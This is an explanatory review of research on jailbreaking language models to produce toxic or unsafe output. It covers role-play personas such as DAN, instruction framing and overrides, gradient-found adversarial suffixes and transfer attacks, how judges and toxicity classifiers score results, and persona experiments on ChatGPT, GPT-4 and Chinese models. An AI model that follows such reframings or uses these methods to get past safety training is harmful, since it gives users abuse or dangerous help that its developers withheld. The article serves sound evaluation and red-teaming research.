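# Role-play, instruction framing and adversarial suffixes: how prompting strategies draw toxic output from language models

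## What is a toxic output, and what are the three prompting strategies?

Companies train the language models behind their chatbots to decline some requests, such as requests for abuse aimed at an ethnic group or for help building a bomb. A user who rewords such a request sometimes gets an answer anyway. A jailbreak is a prompt written for this purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that such attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

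Much of the research concerns three ways of rewording a request. In role-play, the user gives the model a role to play. Instruction framing keeps the request but changes what surrounds it, such as its stated purpose or the authority behind it. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens added to the end of the request, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a computer search has found to make refusal less likely. How well these strategies work depends on the safeguards in place, and a commercial chatbot has several.

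### How developers build a chat model

A language model predicts text. Software splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of human writing while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. That writing includes insults and threats, so a model that has learned to continue web text can also produce them. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) attribute toxic output to this training text in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*.

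A model fresh from pretraining rarely refuses requests. Developers train it to do so later, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against a written set of rules, and an AI system rates the answers instead of people. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a response that declines a request is called a refusal.

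Safety training has an effect even when nobody tries to get round it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed, without any rewording. Dolly, an early open model that had no human-feedback training, answered about 86% of them, while the other five answered 41% to 60%. Many of the questions were tame (the disallowed topics included legal advice and political lobbying), so the figures are a poor guide to serious harm, but they do give a sense of how incomplete early safety training was.

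A model learns to refuse from examples, and it can fail to refuse requests unlike those examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's published rules for model behaviour, acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

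When somebody uses the finished chatbot, the model receives a single text with two main parts. The system prompt comes from the company that runs the service and sets the chatbot's persona, tone and limits. Users normally don't see it. The user prompt is whatever the person types. Since both arrive as tokens, the model has to learn in training which instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then the user's.

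Companies may also place filters around the model, which scan the prompt or the answer for disallowed material and block it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth. It makes experiments harder to interpret, because when a commercial chatbot refuses, an outside tester often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download, the tester is usually testing the model without filters.

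### Toxic output and unsafe output

Toxic output is text that insults, demeans or threatens people or groups. Unsafe output is the wider class of text that developers train a model to withhold, including toxic output and help with dangerous or illegal acts. A recipe for a nerve agent is unsafe even if it is polite, while a comic roast that a user has asked for is rude but harmless. A prompt that draws a rude remark from a model therefore does not always bypass a safeguard. OpenAI's policy against abuse is a default that users can lift, so the model should generally comply if a user asks to be roasted. Neither users nor developers can lift its rule against helping with a bomb.

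Surana and colleagues distinguish explicit toxicity, meaning slurs, threats and profanity, from implicit toxicity, where a polite-sounding sentence conveys a demeaning stereotype. Explicit toxicity is much easier to detect.

Most jailbreak studies measure either hostile speech or dangerous help, so a reader has to check which. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared five kinds of prompt on seven open-weight models. They list violence, self-harm, illegal activity, cybercrime and privacy violation as harms, but not hate speech. Shen and colleagues measured both hostile speech and dangerous help, recording how toxic a classifier rated each answer and whether the answer supplied the requested content.

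One pair of experiments shows why the difference matters. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, with and without persuasive wording. Schneier (2025), in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, reports that persuasion raised compliance from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested three newer models on drug requests alone and found a gain of only 16 percentage points. They attribute part of the drop to the insult having been an easier request. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, in which the insult request succeeded less often than the drug request when neither used persuasion. The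 newer study did not test insults, so it cannot show whether the explanation is right.

### Role-play, framing and suffixes

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as a transformation *T* that turns a harmful request *P* into a new prompt *T*(*P*). The attempt succeeds if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) finds that the response fulfils *P*. The judge compares the response with the original request because *T* may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The strategies differ in what *T* does to the request, and a direct request, with no transformation, is the baseline.

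A role-play prompt tells the model to answer as a named person, a character or a type of person. The rest of the prompt can stay the same word for word. Most role-play is innocent, and some of it legitimately changes what a model may say. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Jailbreak versions typically describe a character with no rules to follow.

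Instruction framing changes the stated purpose, setting, authority or tone of a request while keeping what the user asks for. A hypothetical setting presents the request as fiction, teaching material or a thought experiment. Persuasion uses the techniques people use on one another. Meincke and colleagues took theirs from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). In an instruction override, the user claims that the model's earlier rules no longer apply, often by imitating a command from the system's operator.

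An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make the model less likely to refuse. The attacker states the request openly, without a story or argument to support it.

Researchers often test these alongside two other strategies, which are useful for comparison. Obfuscation means writing the request in a cipher, a code or altered spelling; Niloy and Rahaman also count switching to other languages. Multi-turn conversation means spreading the attempt over several messages, so that each step looks small given what came before.

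The table describes how a request for a mild insult would look in each form.

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for a mild insult and adds nothing |
| Role-play | Casts the model as a bad-tempered innkeeper, then asks the innkeeper for the insult |
| Framing: hypothetical setting | Explains that the insult is a line for a stage comedy |
| Framing: persuasion | Mentions that a respected expert promised the model would help |
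| Framing: instruction override | Claims that the operator has switched off the politeness rules |
| Adversarial suffix | Makes the direct request, followed by a machine-found string |
| Obfuscation | Makes the direct request in a simple cipher |
| Multi-turn conversation | Asks for gentle teasing first, and for the insult a few messages later |

These categories overlap. If the model writes the lines of a rude innkeeper in the stage comedy, the prompt is both a role and a hypothetical setting. Niloy and Rahaman put fictional characters under role-play and fictional scenarios under hypothetical framing, so many prompts could fit either category. Overrides overlap with other strategies too. An early classification, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), found that prompts claiming special privileges were often combined with pretending. The commitment principle in the persuasion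 experiments works by getting a small favour first, which makes it a short multi-turn conversation. Xu and colleagues handle overlap by sorting each method by its dominant mechanism, which is sensible but still leaves room for judgement.

Good experimental design can separate the effects of strategies whose labels overlap. In one of their 2026 comparisons, Meincke and colleagues cast the model as a chemistry student in both versions of the prompt and varied only whether a famous scientist or a stranger asks the question. Because the role is constant, any difference in compliance comes from the framing. Many studies instead compare a complete jailbreak prompt with a bare request, so a role, a story and an override may all change at once.

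### Black-box and white-box access

Role-play and instruction framing require only black-box access, which means the attacker can send text to the model, read the reply, and adjust the next attempt after a refusal. White-box access means having the model itself, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output.

Suffix search usually needs white-box access because there are too many possible strings to search by blind trial and error. Six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow more than 10²⁸ combinations. Gradients indicate which substitutions are likely to help, so the search only has to test a short list at each step.

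The survey by Xu and colleagues supports this. It lists nine methods that use a model's probabilities or gradients to guide their search. Six require full white-box access to the target, and the other three query the target as a black box with help from a surrogate, a second model that the attacker controls. Every other method in the survey, including all those based on human-designed strategies, needs only black-box access. An attacker without access to a company's weights can also run the whole search on an open-weight model and try the resulting string on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when the string works on the closed model too.

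### From trigger strings to shared personas

Researchers were looking for such strings before the chatbots appeared. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find a nonsensical six-token string that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text. They read 100 samples by hand and judged 63% explicitly racist, compared with 2% when they used only the string's one recognisable word. The string also worked on a larger GPT-2 that it wasn't designed for, at a rate of 58%. It went before the text, whereas later work appends a suffix. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the experiment showed how to steer a model but not how to overcome a refusal. A year later, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found that models could produce toxic text without an attack. They collected about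 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had five models continue each one 25 times. Even for openings that a classifier rated non-toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. Those rates depend heavily on the number of tries. When Surana and colleagues took a single continuation per opening from GPT-2, about 4.2% were toxic.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with safety training, and users immediately tried to get past it. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* records several methods that worked by the end of that day, and on 4 December the programmer Simon Willison noted that people were already calling the practice jailbreaking. The best-known method was a persona called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which was supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. In an early exchange that Kotaku published, the persona gives the date as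 14 December 2022. By February 2023, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, users had drawn slurs and endorsements of discrimination from the chatbot with such prompts, and each time OpenAI blocked a version they posted another. Fortune (2023) described these users as anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and university professors. Shen and colleagues later gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts, most of which posted only one. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character, which makes them hard to filter out without also blocking harmless role-play.

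## How is toxic or unsafe output measured?

An experiment on jailbreaks can produce thousands of responses, more than a research team can read, so software usually scores them. Studies of hostile speech use a classifier to rate how toxic each response looks, while studies of dangerous help use a judge to decide whether the model did what the user asked. The results depend heavily on choices that are easy to miss, such as how many times the researchers tried each prompt and whether they counted a partial answer as a success.

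### Toxicity scores

A toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier assigns to a text. Researchers often choose a threshold to convert the score into a label of safe or unsafe. Surana and colleagues use a common one, counting scores of 0.5 and above as unsafe. Their classifier, Perspective API, has been the usual choice in this field. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service, and newspapers used it to moderate reader comments.

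A model's output varies from one try to the next, so Gehman and colleagues used a measure called expected maximum toxicity. The researcher takes *N* prompts, draws *k* continuations of each, keeps the highest score for each prompt and averages those maxima. With *s*ᵢⱼ as the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

If three continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that prompt contributes its highest score, 0.7. A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Neither measure can fall as the number of continuations per prompt, *k*, grows, so two studies are comparable only if they used the same *k*.

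Papers also use these names for different quantities. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report an expected maximum toxicity on toxic openings of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for the version Meta trained to follow instructions. But they describe their toxicity probability as an average score, whereas Gehman and colleagues count prompts. Their figures are still informative for comparing the two Llama versions, but not for comparison with Gehman's.

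Chatbots with safety training add a complication, because they may refuse. The probability of responding is the share of prompts that the model answers:

probability of responding = (number of prompts answered) / (number of prompts)

A prompting strategy can raise average toxicity by making the model answer more often, by making its answers more toxic, or both. Suppose that answers score 0.5 on average and refusals 0.05. If a role-play prompt raises the probability of answering from 0.2 to 0.8, the average over all responses rises from 0.14 to 0.41, even though the answers are no more toxic. Readers cannot distinguish the two effects if a study reports only the average.

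### Perspective API and its closure

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They conclude that it was never fit for the central role it took on. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion, which suits a comment section better than a chatbot. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. Chatbot answers are often much longer, so abuse near the end may not affect the score.

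The classifier has known biases. In early tests that Jigsaw published, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that it too often flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate, while it misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. These biases matter particularly in role-play experiments, because a persona that writes in dialect or mentions its identity can raise the score without being more hostile.

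According to Hartmann and colleagues, the score corresponds to neither severity nor agreement among raters, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Its meaning has also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When another team rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. This makes Gehman's high rates in 2020 even harder to compare with the 4.2% that Surana and colleagues found, because the two teams scored their texts years apart and also used different numbers of tries.

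Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and offers no help with migration. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective experiment on a new model and get a comparable score. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which help researchers check old analyses but not score new text. Anyone replicating an earlier experiment will have to score the old and new responses with the same replacement classifier, which is possible only if the original researchers kept their responses.

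The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with a fixed version.

### Success rates and graded scales

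A toxicity score says little about dangerous help, which can be perfectly polite, so studies of it usually report the attack success rate. If *S*ᵢ is 1 when the judge decides that the response fulfils request *i*, and 0 otherwise, then over *N* requests:

attack success rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is normally the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets fulfilled, and each request may have taken many attempts.

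The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden questions and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten questions in the political category. Answering the others inflates the attack success rate, even though the model has done nothing wrong.

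A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague outline and a complete set of instructions alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a graded alternative. A judge model first decides whether the response is a refusal, so that *refused* is 1 or 0. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

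score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

Every refusal therefore scores 0. An answer rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625.

Researchers from Munich and Montreal used a five-level scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Level 1 is an explicit refusal, level 2 an indirect refusal, level 3 partial compliance, level 4 compliance with reservations and level 5 full compliance. They count level 3 and above as harmful:

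harmful share = (number of responses at level 3 or above) / (number of responses)

Labellers using the five-level scale rated the model's willingness, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted. StrongREJECT is meant to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A willing but incoherent answer can therefore score high on the five-level scale but close to 0 on StrongREJECT.

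A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of judge can affect the results. Suppose three judges score a model's responses to 100 harmful requests. The first, a refusal-phrase rule, counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". The second, a lenient model judge, counts any response that goes along with the request. The third, a strict model judge, counts only responses that provide everything the user asked for.

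| What the response does (invented data) | Responses | Refusal-phrase rule | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in stock words | 40 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses in other words | 15 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Agrees, but gives nothing useful | 20 | Success | Success | Failure |
| Gives part of what the user wanted | 15 | Success | Success | Failure |
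| Gives all of it | 10 | Success | Success | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **60%** | **45%** | **10%** |

The responses are the same in every column. Someone who wanted to count useful partial answers, but not empty ones, would arrive at 25%.

### How reliable are the judges?

Early jailbreak studies often relied on the refusal-phrase rule. Souly and colleagues compared it and eight other automated evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 responses obtained with 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule scored responses 0.484 higher on average than people did, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them 0.161 lower. StrongREJECT and HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour, came within about 0.02 of the human average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so methods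 it ranked as strong tended to be weak.

The researchers traced much of the inflation to the fact that jailbreaks often make the answer worse, which a judge that looks only for refusals misses. They ran 37 methods on Dolphin, an open model trained by its developer not to refuse. Since Dolphin complies anyway, any fall in its score had to come from a poorer answer, and the methods that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the poorer answers. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks.

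Newer judges do better. Xu and colleagues tested seven of them within Security Cube, their evaluation framework, on 300 items that three experts had labelled. They used two measures. One is the gap between the success rate according to people, α_h, and according to the judge, α_j:

gap = |α_h − α_j|

The other is Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far raters agree beyond chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce:

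κ = (*A* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

The human experts had a kappa of 0.84, the value for raters who agree 92% of the time when chance would give 50%. A panel of several model judges had a kappa of 0.80 and the smallest gap, 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had the same kappa as the panel and ran 47 times faster, but its gap was 8.33 points. A judge model that answered only yes or no had a gap of 11.66 points.

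A small gap can hide errors, because ten false successes and ten missed ones cancel out. Xu and colleagues also found that model judges relied on superficial cues, such as an answer opening with "sure", and misjudged harmful content inside fiction. Errors on fiction make strategies harder to compare, since role-play and hypothetical framing tend to produce stories and adversarial suffixes generally don't.

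Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. In the set without refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported.

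Two other studies are less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge reports. Together they determine the error in the success rate:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

On 596 human-labelled responses, a dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated the success rate by about 17%. Three general chat models used as judges had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65. With the worst of them, the measured success rate would have been about 7% of the true rate.

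In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people on 88.3% of one of Mu's datasets, fell as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. Part of the difference comes from the sample, because people labelled only responses that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they confirmed 1,437 of 6,642, or 22% (the text swaps the percentages for confirmed and unconfirmed responses). This selection left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result therefore reflects how judges perform on difficult responses rather than their general error rate, but these are the responses that apparently successful attacks produce.

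Using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly reports as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is:

reported rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Two models with the same true rate of 50% can get different measured rates, even if the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the first model's responses, the measured rate is 60%. If it has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second's, the measured rate is 46%, which makes the second model look much safer. The same problem can arise between strategies, for example if gibberish suffixes cause confused answers that the judge misclassifies as compliance. Knowing *t* and *f* for each strategy would let researchers solve the equation for α, but these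 figures are rarely published.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of drawing unsafe output, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. A model that refuses 95% of the time therefore offers little protection against a user who keeps trying, and a success rate means little unless the study gives the number of attempts.

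The formula fails when the attempts are not independent. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeating a prompt normally produces the same answer, and fifty attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one. Within a single conversation, earlier attempts influence later ones because the model's refusals become part of its input. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

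It can also mislead when *p* is an average over different requests. Suppose a model always answers 5 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 95. Its average is 5%, and after fifty attempts at each request it has still answered only those 5. If every request instead has a 5% chance on each attempt, about 92 of the 100 will succeed at least once in fifty attempts. With a single attempt per request, the average success rate is 5% in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models. As they raised the temperature, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

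Published comparisons have overlooked differences in the number of attempts. One paper reported 89% success for a method that varied the model's sampling settings, against 31% for an adversarial suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. Even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They also put the 160 questions to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many others had scored below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but some elaborate attacks may do no better than repeatedly asking the original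 question.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. JADES, the best performer in Mu's tests, classified 5.8% of failures in one dataset as successes. If such errors were independent, fifty harmless responses would produce at least one false success 95% of the time. The Munich and Montreal researchers found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 small variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

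### Baselines and matched controls

Researchers often express a strategy's effect as a ratio to the baseline, which is misleading when the baseline is close to zero. A rise in toxic responses from 0.1% to 4% is a 40-fold increase, while a rise from 40% to 80% is only a doubling but adds about ten times as many toxic responses. Such ratios are also unstable. If one of 1,000 baseline responses is toxic and 40 of 1,000 role-play responses are, the ratio is 40. One more toxic baseline response would halve the ratio and one fewer would leave it undefined, but either would change the difference between the two rates by only 0.1 percentage points.

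The choice of baseline matters too. A role-play jailbreak may be several hundred words longer than a bare request and far more dramatic, and either feature could change the response without any help from the role. A matched control is a prompt of similar length and tone that lacks only the feature under test. For a character who follows no rules, it could be an equally vivid description of a character with ordinary manners. For an adversarial suffix, it could be a random string with the same number of tokens. Meincke and colleagues did something similar when they kept the chemistry student and changed only who was asking. With the same judge and the same number of attempts on both sides:

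effect of the strategy = success rate with the strategy − success rate with the matched control

The bare request is still worth testing. Suppose it draws toxic output 5% of the time, a control matched for length and tone 20%, and the role-play prompt 30%. Without the control, the role would appear to add 25 percentage points, when 15 of them came from length and tone.

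## Does giving a model a role make it more toxic?

A hostile role can make a model's output much more toxic, while a friendly or neutral role usually has little effect on toxicity. The size of the effect varies widely between models and also depends on what the user asks for. Researchers typically assign the role in the system prompt, then ask the model for remarks about a group of people or have it continue a sentence from the web. Most score the output with Perspective API.

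### ChatGPT with 90 personas

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (2023). In March 2023 they gave 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Sixty-nine were historical or public figures, 12 were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person". The system prompt told the model to imitate the persona's style and vocabulary but did not ask it to be offensive.

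The researchers asked each persona for remarks about more than 120 targets, including countries, religions and professions. They often asked for something negative, and their main results come from those requests. They collected five responses for each persona and target and kept the highest toxicity score. In a second experiment, each persona continued 2,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* once each. The two experiments produced just over 500,000 responses.

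| Persona | Toxicity of remarks (highest of five) | Probability of responding | Toxicity of continuations (one try) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
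| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The hostile descriptions raised the toxicity of remarks almost sixfold. They also nearly eliminated refusals. The model responded to 96% of requests for toxic remarks as a bad person, compared with 13% without a persona. But the role affected how hostile the answers were as well as how often the model gave them. As a businessperson, the model responded about half the time, yet its toxicity score of 0.15 was close to the score with no persona. As a sportsperson, it responded slightly less often than as a democratic politician but scored higher.

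Famous names had much less influence on the sentence continuations. Dictators averaged 0.16 there, against 0.42 to 0.53 for the hostile descriptions. It seems that a dictator's name mattered mainly when the user was already asking for something negative, whereas "a nasty person" was enough to make the model abusive without such a request. (About half of the sentence openings were toxic themselves, so this was not a neutral setting either.)

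Toxicity also differed between personas in the same category. Among male politicians, Nelson Mandela scored 0.13 and Richard Nixon 0.35. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the probability of "bad" correlated with the persona's toxicity at 0.7. This suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo's output reflected each person's reputation, which may have little to do with how the person spoke.

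The wording of the request also affected toxicity, which averaged 0.17 across the personas when the researchers asked for a remark about the target, 0.28 when they asked for something bad and 0.32 when they asked for something toxic. Even with the neutral wording, more than 8% of responses scored above 0.5, so a user of a product built on such a persona could receive abuse without asking for it.

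### Why GPT-4 seemed less affected

Later that year, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, reported that roles had only a modest effect on GPT-4. They first scored the toxicity of 52,002 responses to everyday instructions. The average was 0.027, and only 13 responses scored above 0.5. Several of these came from requests for an insult or an aggressive conversation, so the researchers wrote 20 requests for insults in various literary styles. GPT-4 answered all of them, with an average toxicity of 0.478 over five runs. GPT-4 refused when they asked for insults aimed at an identifiable group, such as a nationality or gender.

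They then repeated the insult requests and ten randomly chosen everyday prompts with three sets of five roles. They took two of the sets from a public collection of role-play prompts.

| Role | Toxicity, insult requests | Toxicity, everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.543 | 0.104 |
| Random roles from the collection | 0.387 | 0.068 |
| Most toxic roles from the collection | 0.503 | 0.192 |
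| Foul-mouthed film and television characters | 0.581 | 0.126 |

Random roles made the insults milder, and foul-mouthed characters made them only slightly worse. The foul-mouthed characters raised the score by 0.038, which is less than the difference between the study's measurements without a role, 0.478 in one experiment and 0.543 in another. The most toxic roles nearly doubled the score on everyday prompts, but that score was low to begin with. Zhang, Shen and colleagues concluded that the content of the request matters more than the role.

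One of their arguments for this is weaker than it looks. The average toxicity of the most toxic roles fell from 0.722 with the prompts that accompanied them in the collection to 0.192 with everyday prompts. But the researchers had picked those roles because their original prompts produced the most toxic responses, so some fall was inevitable.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Deshpande and colleagues kept the highest of five scores, which inflates the result, but that can't be the main reason. Their sentence continuations were generated only once each, and the scores still rose from 0.09 to between 0.42 and 0.53 with the hostile descriptions.

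The change of model does not fully explain the result either. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of OpenAI's models, compared many system prompts on 1,200 toxic sentence openings, and the same role-play prompt produced the highest toxicity on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its role-play prompts gave the model unpleasant traits or the style of people known for offensive remarks. GPT-4 also complied more often than GPT-3.5 when Zhang, Shen and colleagues gave both models their insult requests without a role. GPT-3.5 declined about 14% of them and averaged 0.334.

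The requests are a more likely explanation. GPT-4 already answered every insult request, so no role could make it answer more often. Deshpande's model rarely responded to hostile requests without a persona, so a role could change its behaviour a great deal. GPT-4 did refuse to write insults aimed at groups, and a role might have made the most difference there, but the role experiment used only untargeted insults and everyday prompts.

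The choice of roles probably contributed too. The collection includes characters such as the hard-working head of a technology company, and Deshpande's businesspeople also scored close to the no-persona level. None of the sets was built around a bare description like "a nasty person", which had the strongest effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most direct test would be to give GPT-4 Deshpande's personas and requests unchanged. The existing results are compatible, because a mild role has little effect and a hostile one adds little when the model already complies with a request for an insult.

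### Four Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, came closer to repeating Deshpande's experiment. They translated most of the same personas into Chinese, dropping those unsuitable for a Chinese setting, and used the same six ways of asking for a remark, this time about 240 social groups in China. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo and Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard. They collected three responses for each combination of persona, group and wording, about 1.48 million texts in total. As in the earlier study, they kept the highest score from each combination, but they explicitly left out refusals.

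For the bare descriptions, Liu and colleagues divided each score by the same model's score with no persona, for the same group and wording, and took the median of these ratios. The results range from almost no change to more than a fortyfold increase. Because these ratios can mislead when the baseline is low, the table also gives the median score for the various kinds of request and the average number of points a category of personas added.

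| Model | Median ratio with a hostile persona | Median toxicity score | Average increase over no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | About 9.4 ("hateful", asked for something toxic) | About 0.04 | 0.145 (bare descriptions) |
| DeepSeek | Above 10 ("nasty") | 0.06 to 0.08 for most requests, 0.14 for something toxic | Almost 0.40 (dictators before AD 1000) |
| Ernie | Above 40 ("dreadful", asked for something good) | Below 0.03 for neutral or positive requests, 0.10 to 0.12 for hostile ones | 0.21 to 0.22 (bare descriptions and male sportspeople) |
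| Hunyuan | Typically 1 to 1.3 | About 0.08 | 0.075 (bare descriptions) |

Ernie's ratio is the largest, but DeepSeek had the largest increase in points. Since a toxicity score cannot exceed 1, a ratio above 40 requires a score below 0.025 without a persona. Even so, Ernie was asked to say something good about the group, so the persona must have changed the answer considerably.

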